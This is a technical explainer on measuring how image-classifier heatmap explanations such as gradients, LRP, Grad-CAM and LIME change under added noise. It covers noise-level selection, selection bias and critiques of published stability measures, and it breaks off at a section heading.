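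Researchers should write down the noise levels before comparing any explainers on the test images. With five levels and six explainers, they can easily find a level that makes a favourite look good.

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the model classifies 224 × 224 photographs, and the tester allows at most 5% of labels to change and a median score change of at most 15% of the margin. The pilot sweep on 500 images gives these results:

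| Noise level | Labels changed | Median score change, share of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.004 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.008 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 0.016 | 2.6% | 6% |
| 0.032 | 4.8% | 13% |
| 0.064 | 12% | 31% |

The ceiling of 0.032 is approximate, because the 4.8% rate comes from only 24 of 500 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%. The floor is 0.002, so the five levels, each double the last, are 0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.016 and 0.032. The few images whose labels change even at these levels need separate treatment.

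The tester now runs two deterministic explainers, A and B, on the test images and gets these average correlations:

| Noise level | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.004 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.008 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.016 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.032 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Testing only at 0.008 would rank A first, and testing only at 0.016 would rank B first. Each ranking would be correct for its noise level. Curves could cross like this if B's heatmaps combined fine detail, which faint noise destroys, with a broad pattern that survives much stronger noise.

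The average over the noise levels depends on which levels are tested. Here the averages are 0.79 for A and 0.81 for B, which looks like a tie. If the tester had stopped at 0.016, they would be 0.88 and 0.83, and A would seem clearly better. Publishing both curves and stating that they cross at about 0.012 is more informative. Someone whose camera has a noise level of 0.007 would then choose A if stability were the only concern.

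Suppose a third explainer uses random sampling, and two runs on the same clean image have an average correlation of 0.84. Its correlations at the five noise levels are 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.01. Only the last two are clearly below 0.84, so the tester can report only that noise had no detectable effect at the three lower levels. The explainer's correlation at 0.002 is lower than A's (0.84 against 0.98), but this doesn't show that it is less stable under noise, because its runs differ just as much on clean images.

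Several models can be compared at the same noise levels, none of which should exceed the lowest of the models' ceilings. This shows which model's heatmaps change least under a given amount of noise. Alternatively, each model can get the level at which, say, 3% of its labels change, to show which model's heatmaps change most when the predictions are equally disturbed. A model whose predictions tolerate noise well would get stronger noise in the second test, so its rank could differ greatly between the two tests.

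## When a noisy image can no longer be compared with the clean one

Low similarity between the clean and noisy heatmaps is evidence against an explainer only if the model processes both images in the same way. If noise changes what the model computes, a faithful heatmap should usually change too, and one that stays the same may be wrong about one of the images. Setting a single noise limit for a whole dataset does not solve this problem, because some images are much closer to a decision boundary than others.

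In an extreme example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a model misclassified about half of the noisy copies of a single image when the noise was uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. Widening the limits to ±0.06 raised the error rate to 85%. With Gaussian noise and a sigma of 0.04, the model classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. If the image had been near only a single flat boundary, random noise could not have pushed more than half of the copies across it. The image was probably close to several boundaries, or the noise consistently pushed the scores in one direction.

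### Testing each heatmap on its own image

Comparing two heatmaps shows that they differ, but not whether they should. To find out, the tester can check each heatmap against the model. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure does this, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives its formula as

infidelity = average of (M · I − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

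Here M is the heatmap of image x, S is the class score and I is a random change to the image. M · I is the drop in score that the heatmap predicts when I is subtracted from the image, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

Take the earlier example of the score g(x, y) = x + 100xy, where noise moves the image from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) and the gradient heatmap changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). For I = (0, 0.001), the drops are:

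| | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drop in score | 0 | 0.001 |
| Predicted by the clean heatmap | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted by the noisy heatmap | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Each heatmap is accurate for its own image but not for the other, so the heatmap needed to change. If the clean heatmap had also been accurate for the noisy image, the change would have been unnecessary. With 100 random perturbations per image, this check takes 202 forward passes for a pair of images. Small perturbations suit heatmaps that measure sensitivity, while larger ones suit heatmaps that measure contribution.

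### The predicted label changes

The simplest rule is to stop comparing heatmaps once the predicted label changes. Checking the label takes one forward pass, but this rule can exclude an image because of a tiny change in the scores. If "cat" scores 5.00 and "dog" 4.99, a change of 0.02 can flip the label even though the model computes almost the same thing.

The check also misses cases where the label stays the same but the reasons for it change. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* illustrates this with a small network trained on a toy dataset of two circles. All the noisy copies of a point kept its label, but some produced internal activations far from the original's and similar to those of the other class.

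*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes a related argument about two models instead of two images. A reliable model and a compromised one have the same measured accuracy and calibration before deployment, so checking only their outputs would not distinguish them. Their explanations differ, however, and so does their accuracy after deployment.

### The target score moves too far

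A stricter limit restricts how much the target class score can change. Kiourti and colleagues call two images similar if their scores for the predicted class differ by at most δ and the distance between the images is at most ρ. The tester can set δ separately for each image as a share of the margin between its top two scores. If those scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, so a tolerance of 15% allows the target score to change by up to 0.3.

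This check misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a cat's ears contribute 4 to the "cat" score and its fur contributes 1, and noise swaps these contributions. The score is still 5, but a faithful heatmap should now highlight the fur. The check also misses a rise in the "dog" score from 3 to 4.9 if the "cat" score stays at 5, even though the label nearly flips. Also measuring the change in the margin between the two scores would catch the second case but not the first.

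A moved score does not always justify a changed heatmap, either, because the gradient can stay the same while the score changes.

### Internal activations move

To check whether noise has changed the reasons for a model's prediction, the tester can record a late layer's activations for the clean and noisy images, then divide the norm of their difference by the norm of the clean activations. The same calculation for two ordinary photographs of the same class provides a comparison. If noise changes the activations by 5% and switching photographs changes them by 60%, the noise has probably had little effect on that layer.

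The choice of layer matters because the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions. If the evidence for a class moves from the left of the picture to the right, these averages can stay the same, even though a correct heatmap must change.

Checking every layer would solve this but could make the test meaningless. A ReLU network's gradient changes only when units switch, so if the tester accepts only noisy images for which no unit switches, the plain gradient gets a perfect similarity of 1, even if it is very unstable under ordinary noise. The limit must therefore allow some internal change, and the tester has to decide how much by judging which changes a good explanation should ignore.

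### The image leaves the training distribution

Strong noise can produce images unlike anything in the training data. A heatmap may correctly describe the model's behaviour on such an image but give little information about how the model handles normal images.

Accuracy is not a reliable way to check whether a noisy image can still be compared with the clean one. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) compared card transactions from a training period with those from four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had significantly different distributions, but a random forest classifier showed no significant loss of performance. An anomaly detector got worse over the later periods, so the result depends on the model. These were natural changes in tabular data, so the study supports the general point but does not show how much noise can be added to an image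 before the comparison stops being valid.

A tester could use a small filter to measure fine grain in a sample of training images and in the noisy test images, and set the limit at the grain level that 95% of the training images stay below. This would miss noise in unusual places. For example, X-rays may have plenty of grain inside the body but a perfectly black background. Noise in that background would be new to the model even if the image's average grain stayed within the normal range.

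A statistical test that only checks whether the noisy and clean images differ would be too strict, because with 50,000 pixels it could detect noise far too faint to affect the model.

### Which class to explain after the label changes

If noise changes the predicted label from "cat" to "dog", the tester can explain either class. The "cat" heatmap shows what still supports the original label, and the "dog" heatmap shows what supports the new one. Comparing the clean image's "cat" heatmap with the noisy image's "dog" heatmap mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of switching classes.

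Computing both heatmaps for both images separates the two effects. The similarities below are invented.

| Comparison | Similarity | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean "cat" and noisy "cat" | 0.80 | Noise |
| Clean "dog" and noisy "dog" | 0.76 | Noise |
| Clean "cat" and clean "dog" | 0.35 | Class |
| Clean "cat" and noisy "dog" | 0.30 | Both |

Software that automatically explains the top-scoring class would report a similarity of 0.30, although noise alone lowers it only to about 0.8. A stability test should therefore keep explaining the original class. Explaining the newly predicted class instead helps test whether someone who sees only the noisy image would get a sensible explanation of its label.

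Some comparisons are invalid even when both heatmaps are computed for the original class. If the "cat" score has dropped sharply, the "cat" heatmap may show only weak leftover evidence. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its heatmap may be all zeros, which makes the Pearson correlation undefined. The tester should report how often this happens instead of silently dropping these images.

### Dropping images can make a heatmap look more stable

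Many tests keep only the images whose predicted label stays the same after noise is added. As the noise increases, a larger share of the remaining images are ones the model classifies with a wide margin. If their heatmaps are also more stable, the test will overestimate the average heatmap similarity at high noise.

Suppose a test uses 600 easy images, which all keep their labels, and 400 hard ones, which often do not. Among the hard images, those that keep their labels have the same average similarity as those that don't.

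| Noise level | Similarity, easy | Similarity, hard | Hard images that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 380 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 240 |
| 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 40 |

The degradation curve depends on which images the tester averages:

| Noise level | Share retained | Average, label kept at this level | Average, label kept at all levels | Average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
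| 0.01 | 98% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The heatmaps of both groups get steadily worse, but when the noise doubles, the average for the retained images rises from 0.77 to 0.79 because 200 hard images drop out.

Averaging the same 640 images at every level removes this false improvement. These are still mostly easy images, so the result applies only to images whose labels stay the same at every noise level. The tester should report the curve for this fixed set and the share of images that keep their label at each level. A second curve, averaged over all images with heatmaps always computed for the original class, shows how much the selection changes the result.

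The same bias can affect comparisons between models. A model that changes more labels also loses more of its hard images, which can make its heatmaps look more stable. Comparing the models only on images where both keep their labels avoids this.

When each image has several noise draws, similarities should first be averaged within each image. Otherwise, an image that keeps its label in all ten draws counts ten times as much as one that keeps it in a single draw.

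### Rewarding both stability and change

Sarkar and colleagues use the images whose labels change instead of discarding them. They tested six CAM methods on four models (ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer), with 1,000 images from each of five datasets. Their score multiplies two quantities:

- Consistency is the median rank-biased overlap between the clean and noisy heatmaps of images that keep their label.
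- Responsiveness measures how well the overlap predicts whether the label has changed. A simple classifier makes the prediction, and its score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Grad-CAM++ had the highest overall score on all four models. The following scores are for Gaussian noise, ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50.

| Method | Variance 0.0005 | Variance 0.006 | Variance 0.01 |
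|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 0.650 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| XGradCAM | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| AblationCAM | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

EigenCAM drops from first place to second-last. It builds its heatmap from the main pattern in the feature maps, without using the target class. Sarkar and colleagues explain that EigenCAM benefits from its stability under weak noise, which changes few labels, but does worse under stronger noise because more labels change and its heatmap responds too little.

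This explanation does not fully account for the numbers. Responsiveness cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.650 requires a consistency of at least 0.650. If consistency had stayed that high, a score of 0.215 would require a responsiveness of 0.33 or less, well below the roughly 0.5 that an explainer that ignores the class should get. EigenCAM's consistency therefore probably fell too, but the paper does not list the two components separately. It also does not report the share of images that kept their label, so readers cannot tell how much selection affects the consistency scores.

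The scores at the two higher variances are identical to three decimals for all six methods. The same is true of every other type of noise in the table, so the table provides no evidence about what happens as noise increases from medium to high. Poisson noise has no strength setting in the experiment, yet its scores differ between "low" and "medium". These oddities are a good reason not to rely on small differences between scores.

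Responsiveness also assumes that a heatmap should change when the label does. This is reasonable if the explainer switches to the new class, but the published algorithm does not specify the target class. If the explainer keeps targeting the original class, the heatmap may have little reason to change when the two classes were nearly tied. Even if it switches, the model may use the same part of the face to recognize both classes, as with two dog breeds. Reporting consistency and responsiveness separately would be more informative than reporting their product, because a product of 0.45 could mean 0.9 and 0.5 or the reverse.

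### Dividing by the change in the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* allows the heatmap to change more if the model's behaviour changes more. For a clean image x and a noisy copy y with the same label, its relative output stability is

max ‖(M(x) − M(y)) / M(x)‖ / max(‖S(x) − S(y)‖, ε)

S is now the list of all class scores, and we divide by M(x) separately for each pixel. The outer maximum is over the noisy copies, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability instead uses the percentage change in internal activations as the denominator, so it can account for changes in how the model reaches the same label. For both measures, lower values mean a more stable explanation.

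If the numerator is 0.4 and the class scores move by 2, the ratio is 0.2. If the numerator is only 0.1 but the scores move by 0.05, the ratio is 2. The second heatmap changed less, but its result is ten times worse because the class scores moved much less.

The ratio has practical problems:

- If the scores barely move, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes huge. Because the measure takes the maximum, one such copy can determine the result.
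- Many Grad-CAM pixels are exactly zero, so calculating a percentage change requires another small constant, which can dominate the result.
- Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its labels and the pattern of its gradient heatmaps unchanged but halves the ratio.

The experiments used three tabular datasets, with 100 test points and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad's explanations were the most stable on average, but this may not hold for images. A plot of heatmap change against score change, with one point per noisy copy, would show the same relationship without dividing by numbers close to zero.

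### Separating the explainer from the model

Kiourti and colleagues argue that standard measures penalize explainers for weaknesses of the model. Their alternative, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between an image's heatmap and the heatmaps of other images that the model scores similarly. They create these other images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each test image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

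The test of OSR compared an accurate model with an inaccurate one on each of three datasets. OSR ranked the explainers in the same order for both models on each dataset, while a standard sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the standard measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the model with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for the model with 56.9%.

The argument is right that a heatmap should be allowed to follow the model, but there are several reasons to doubt that OSR isolates the explainer:

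- The tolerance is loose. The example images use a δ of 5, and if the other scores stay the same, a change of 5 in one class score changes its odds against each other class by a factor of about 148.
- The published formula for training the GAN penalises images whose score has dropped by less than δ, and stops penalising them once it has dropped by δ or more. Taken literally, this pushes images away from the original score.
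- Two images can have equal scores but completely different gradients, so matching the scores does not remove the model's influence.
- OSR does not rescale the heatmaps. An explainer that always outputs small numbers could rank well on every model, so a consistent ranking is not proof of a good measure.

SmoothGrad also ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, which measures how well a heatmap predicts the effect of removing pixels. More fundamentally, someone who uses one particular model may not care whether the explainer or the model causes the instability, because an explanation is hard to use if the heatmap changes while the label stays the same. The cause matters more when deciding whether to replace the explainer or retrain the model.

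### Reliability axioms and their limits

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose four axioms. An explanation should change little when

- the input changes slightly
- two features that carry the same information are merged
- the model changes slightly during training or retraining
- the distribution of the data shifts slightly.

The score for the first axiom is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the clean image's heatmap and those of copies with Gaussian noise added. A score of 1 means the heatmap did not change. The average includes every noisy copy, even those the model labels differently from the clean image, so an explainer can score lower for correctly reflecting a change in the model's prediction.

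Sengupta and colleagues prove that the first axiom can conflict with faithfulness. They call an explainer locally faithful if, for some positive constant c,

distance between heatmaps ≥ c × change in the model's output

If arbitrarily small noise can make the output jump by at least η, the heatmap must then change by at least cη. The axiom requires the heatmap's change to shrink to zero as the noise does, so no explainer can satisfy both conditions.

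In ordinary neural networks, the label can change abruptly but the class scores change continuously, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the scores. The inequality still gives a useful bound. For example, if c is 0.1 and every noisy copy changes the score by 3, Δ is at least 0.3 and the reliability score cannot exceed 0.77.

But this definition of faithfulness excludes some correct explanations. A linear model has the same gradient for every image even though its score varies, so its gradient heatmap fails the condition despite measuring sensitivity exactly. Gradient times input meets the condition because its values change with the pixels. Whether a heatmap should change therefore depends on whether it measures sensitivity or contribution.

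Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from jumps. The second option is similar to keeping only images whose labels stay the same, so it can introduce the same selection bias.

They also accept that a constant explainer gets a perfect score, and describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. One of their experiments casts doubt on whether it is necessary. Gradient times input was the most useful of four methods for choosing features to predict an outcome, with an R² of 0.87, but its reliability over time was only 0.21. The constant explainer had a reliability of 1 and an R² of about zero. Gradient times input was much more reliable under input noise, with a Δ of 0.14 and therefore a score of about 0.88.

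## How gradient-based heatmaps degrade as noise rises

In a 2020 comparison using one small network, tiny images and a single noise level, the average correlation between clean and noisy heatmaps ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, depending on the gradient-based explainer. Later studies used larger images and stronger noise, but they also measured similarity differently, so the results can't be combined into a single degradation curve.

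### Five explainers on one small network

The table below covers the ReLU network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without stabilising measures. The network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The researchers added up the absolute values of the three colour channels to get one score per pixel.

| Explainer | Average PCC at noise level 0.025 | Standard deviation |
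|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.06 |

With 10,000 images, the standard error of each average is about 0.001, so the choice of test images does not explain the order. The order was also the same on a second network, trained to produce stable heatmaps. Correlations for single images vary much more. A gradient heatmap one standard deviation above the average for that method has a correlation of 0.44, which is the average for gradient times input.

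Because the heatmaps use absolute values, these correlations ignore changes of sign. Signed heatmaps would give different correlations and might narrow or widen the gaps.

For lower noise levels, only the gradient has exact figures. Its correlation fell by 0.27 as noise rose from 0 to 0.005, by 0.16 from 0.005 to 0.01, and then by about 0.08 for each further 0.005. Some of this flattening is inevitable, because a correlation that is already low has less room to fall. The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient probably contribute too. A network with smooth units and almost the same accuracy had higher correlations at 0.005 (0.81 against 0.73) and 0.01 (0.63 against 0.57), but nearly the same one at 0.025 (0.34). This fits the idea that jumps lower the correlation mostly at low noise, although one pair of networks is weak evidence.

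The researchers repeated the gradient test with Laplace noise and got very similar results. They also ran it with random pixels turned black or white, changing about 13 of the 1,024 pixels at the highest noise level. They did not run these tests with the other four explainers, so the ranking in the table applies only to Gaussian noise.

### Why the explainers rank in this order

The plain gradient comes last because it consists only of slopes at a single point, and the method does nothing to dampen changes in them.

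Gradient times input multiplies the same slopes by pixel values that are nearly identical in both images. This raises the correlation by 0.12 without making the slopes more stable.

Integrated Gradients includes the same kind of multiplication but also averages the gradients along a path, and its correlation is another 0.09 higher. Multiplying by the image may therefore account for more than half of its advantage over the plain gradient on this network (0.12 of 0.21). This split is approximate because the two effects may not add up exactly.

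Guided backpropagation is more stable, probably because fewer terms cancel. A pixel's gradient is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the class score, and many of the terms have opposite signs. If the positive terms add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9, the gradient is 1. Noise that switches off units contributing 1 to the positive total reduces that total by only a tenth, but it reduces the gradient to 0. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, so its result is less often a small difference between two large numbers.

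LRP goes further. In the version that Dombrowski and colleagues used, all layers except the first and last follow this rule:

share of unit i = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺] × share of unit j

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. No share can be negative, so the shares can't cancel each other out.

The rule also removes much of the effect of ReLU switching. Suppose a unit receives outputs of 2 and 0.01 from two ReLUs, through weights of 1 and 3. The gradient passes back 1 to the first ReLU and 3 to the second, even though the second is barely active. LRP divides the unit's relevance in proportion to output times weight, 2 × 1 and 0.01 × 3, so the second ReLU receives only 1.5%. If noise switches the second ReLU off, the gradient loses its larger term, while LRP reassigns only that 1.5%.

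### Stable heatmaps that barely depend on the model

It is tempting to conclude that LRP and guided backpropagation are the better explainers. But a heatmap can also be stable because it hardly depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a check for this:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of one or more layers with random numbers, which destroys what those layers had learned.
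3. Compute the heatmap again for the same image and class, and compare the two.

If the heatmap stays almost the same, it can reveal little about the layers the tester destroyed. Dombrowski and colleagues mention that some explainers were visually appealing but insensitive to the model. They also cite Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), who analyzed why many propagation-based explainers fail the check.

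A small calculation shows how the positive-weight rule can cause such a failure. Take a network with two units per layer. In each backward step, the first unit passes 70% of its share to the first unit of the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% of its share to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table follows two heatmaps, one starting at each unit.

| Layers passed | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit |
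|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 4 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 56.7%, 43.3% |

After four layers, the starting point hardly matters, so the heatmaps for the "cat" and "dog" scores are almost identical. Randomising the last layer would also have little effect, because it changes only the starting shares.

Changes that noise causes in the late layers fade in the same way. The mixing that makes the heatmap stable under noise therefore also makes it insensitive to the class and to the late layers. A real network's weights determine how strong this effect is. No mixing occurs if each unit in a layer passes its share to a separate part of the layer below.

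Guided backpropagation seems to have a similar weakness, since it produces nearly identical heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same picture. Its correlation of 0.78 may therefore be partly due to image edges that it highlights for any class.

There are also reasons not to dismiss an explainer over one failed check. LRP is a family of rules, and the ones that keep negative weights can preserve differences between classes that the positive-weight rule loses. Randomising only the late layers leaves the early ones intact, so even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its pattern. The outcome also depends on the similarity measure, as Yeh and colleagues' results with signed and absolute rank correlations show.

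The randomisation check is most useful alongside the noise test, using the same images and similarity score. Suppose LRP heatmaps have a correlation of 0.91 with the originals under noise and 0.88 after the tester randomises the last two layers. The 0.91 is then weak evidence that LRP reflects those layers stably. It would be much stronger evidence if the correlation after randomisation were 0.30.

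### Random changes to ImageNet photographs

In Ghorbani and colleagues' random control, the clean and altered heatmaps of ImageNet photographs shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. This was true of all three explainers they tested on SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image.

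The random shifts of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale had the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise at a level of 0.031, although they were not Gaussian. That level is slightly above the highest one in the CIFAR-10 test.

The top 1,000 pixels make up about 2% of a photograph, so two random heatmaps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. An overlap just below 30% is far above chance, but it still means that most of the top pixels have changed.

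With the same limit on the change to each pixel, deliberate changes were "far more effective" than random ones at lowering both the overlap and the rank correlation. The plots show the size of the gap, but the text gives no average. The researchers also measured how far the heatmap's centre of mass moved, and found that this matched their own impression of the change better than the other two scores did. By this measure, random changes left the heatmap's overall shape largely intact and disturbed only local patches, while deliberate changes could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture.

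An overlap below 30% may therefore be less of a problem than it seems for someone who only wants to know which object the heatmap highlights, but it is a real problem for anyone who interprets individual pixels.

### Grad-CAM and similar heatmaps under stronger noise

Coarse heatmaps should tolerate more noise, and the studies that test them add more noise. Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, compared Grad-CAM with two of their group's own explainers on a ResNet50 network. Their Feature Explanation Method (FEM) marks the unusually strong cells in each feature map of the last convolutional layer and adds them up. It uses neither gradients nor a target class. The multilayered version, MLFEM, applies FEM at 16 depths and merges the results.

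The noise settings in this study run from 25 to 200 on a 0 to 255 scale. Each setting k is the size that 95% of the noise values should stay below, and sigma is k/2. The published algorithm redraws every value beyond k/2, or one sigma, which would reject about a third of all draws, but the text describes redraws as rare. If the code worked this way, the noise was only about half as strong as intended.

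| Setting k | Intended sigma, 0 to 255 | Intended noise level | Noise level with the published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The researchers made five noisy copies of each of 50 photographs at every noise setting and separated the copies that kept their label from those that didn't. They compared clean and noisy heatmaps using the Lipschitz ratio, which is the change in the heatmap divided by the change in the image. They report how much this ratio changed from each noise setting to the next, and conclude that it does not increase with the noise.

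From these percentages it is possible to work out how much the heatmaps themselves changed. For FEM on images that kept their label, the ratio fell by 40%, 29% and 23% as k rose from 25 to 50, 75 and 100. The noise became four times as strong, so the change in the heatmap grew by a factor of about 4 × 0.60 × 0.71 × 0.77 = 1.3. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Explainer | Growth in heatmap change, label kept | Growth in heatmap change, label changed |
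|---|---|---|
| FEM | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| MLFEM | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1.2 |

These factors are probably slightly too high, because clipping keeps the noise from growing a full four times. Still, quadrupling the noise setting increased the change in the heatmaps by only 20% to 50%, so most of the change was already present at the lowest setting. Zhukov and colleagues treat the levelling-off of the ratio as a sign of a good explainer and rank FEM first. The levelling-off could equally mean that the heatmaps had already changed almost as much as they could. Tests at lower noise levels would be needed to see how that change developed.

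The paper describes the results for the two groups of images as similar. This is expected for FEM, which ignores the class. Grad-CAM's two factors differ more, perhaps because its heatmaps for images with a changed label had already moved further at the lowest noise level. The images in each group also change with the noise level, so the difference is hard to interpret.

Zhukov and colleagues also report Pearson correlations between each heatmap and a map of where people looked in the picture. Readers could easily mistake these for the usual noise-test score, which compares each heatmap with the clean one. Between settings 25 and 50, the correlation with where people looked changed by less than 5% for FEM on images that kept their label. The heatmaps themselves may have changed more, because a heatmap can change considerably without getting closer to, or further from, the places people look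 at.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for clean and noisy images. They trained three convolutional networks to detect malaria in 224 × 224 images of single blood cells and added Gaussian noise with sigmas from 0.02 to 0.5. The Spearman correlation between the clean and noisy heatmaps stayed above 0.9 under mild noise and then fell. At a sigma of 0.05, Grad-CAM still highlighted the same region, though more faintly and over a wider area. At 0.5, the highlight had moved well away from that region.

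These sigmas probably refer to pixel values from 0 to 1. If the noise was added after ImageNet normalisation, the noise levels on that scale were less than a quarter of the stated values.

At the strongest noise, the model fails along with the heatmap. EfficientNet-B0, whose Grad-CAM heatmaps were the least stable overall, had an accuracy of 98% at a sigma of 0.10, 59% at 0.35 and 51% at 0.5. With two equally common classes, 51% is no better than guessing, so a faithful heatmap need not stay the same.

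Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that explanations become unreliable even while predictions remain accurate. The relevant evidence comes from moderate noise levels, such as a sigma of 0.10, where the three networks still classified 90% to 98% of the test images correctly. But they also observe that Grad-CAM's stability closely follows the model's confidence, which suggests that some of the change in its heatmaps reflects a real change in the model's output.

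### Newer networks and transformers

Bhusal and colleagues tested the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). For ImageNette, they used a ResNet-18 with 224 × 224 images. They compared heatmaps by SSIM on 1,000 images per dataset, using only noise that left the label unchanged. On networks with ordinary training, similarity fell rapidly as the noise increased. The paper plots these results without giving exact values, but the curves show that heatmaps degrade rapidly on the larger ImageNette images too.

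The same study gives exact values for relative output stability, where lower values mean a more stable heatmap. The numbers below are for the networks with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 5.56 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, the plain gradient looks more stable than Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what Dombrowski and colleagues found. The two stability measures capture different properties, and a few pixels with scores near zero can dominate one of them, relative output stability. The reversal therefore doesn't refute the earlier ranking, but a claim that one explainer is "more stable" is incomplete without the measure used.

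There is much less evidence for transformers. Kanamugire and Djoumessi adapted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The heatmap concentrated on a small dot inside the parasite and stayed there when they added Gaussian noise. They left the transformer out of their quantitative heatmap tests, so this observation is based on example images. Sarkar and colleagues' 2025 study also included a vision transformer, but tested only CAM methods.

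A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study with a degradation curve for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or LRP on a vision transformer or a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Anyone using these methods on such a model needs to measure its curve directly, because the correlations from a six-layer CIFAR-10 network are not a reliable estimate of it.

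## How LIME, SHAP and occlusion heatmaps respond to noise

LIME, SHAP, RISE and occlusion never compute a gradient, so the gradient jumps that disturb plain gradient heatmaps don't affect them directly. Their heatmaps can still change for four reasons when someone adds noise to the image. The model may score the masked images differently, the image may divide into different superpixels, the hidden regions may get a different fill colour, and the explainer may draw new random masks. New masks change the heatmap even without noise, and they can account for most of the measured change if the test doesn't control for them.

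### LIME step by step

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the five steps of LIME's default procedure for images. Noise affects each step differently.

1. LIME divides the image into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. Noise changes the colours, so boundaries can move and superpixels can split or merge.
2. It computes a fill colour for each superpixel, by default the superpixel's own average colour. If the boundaries stay put, averaging removes most of the noise. In a 224 × 224 image with 72 superpixels, each has about 700 pixels, so a sigma of 0.025 shifts the average by only about 0.001.
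3. It draws 1,000 random masks, in which each superpixel has an even chance of being visible. A new run normally draws new masks.
4. The model scores the 1,000 masked images. Noise in the visible superpixels changes these scores.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Masked images with few hidden superpixels get more weight. The weights depend only on the number of hidden superpixels, so noise cannot change them while the masks stay the same.

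If all masked images had equal weight, then as the number of masks grew, a superpixel's coefficient would approach the average score when the superpixel is visible minus the average score when it is hidden.

With the default fill, hiding a patch of even blue sky in a clean image replaces it with the same blue, so the patch's coefficient is close to zero. In the noisy image, hiding the patch removes its noise, so the coefficient measures how the model reacts to that noise.

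A fixed black or grey fill does not depend on the image, so noise does not change it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the average colour of the whole image, which random noise barely changes. But if the code clips pixel values, noise brightens dark images on average, and therefore the fill colour too.

### How a new segmentation changes the heatmap

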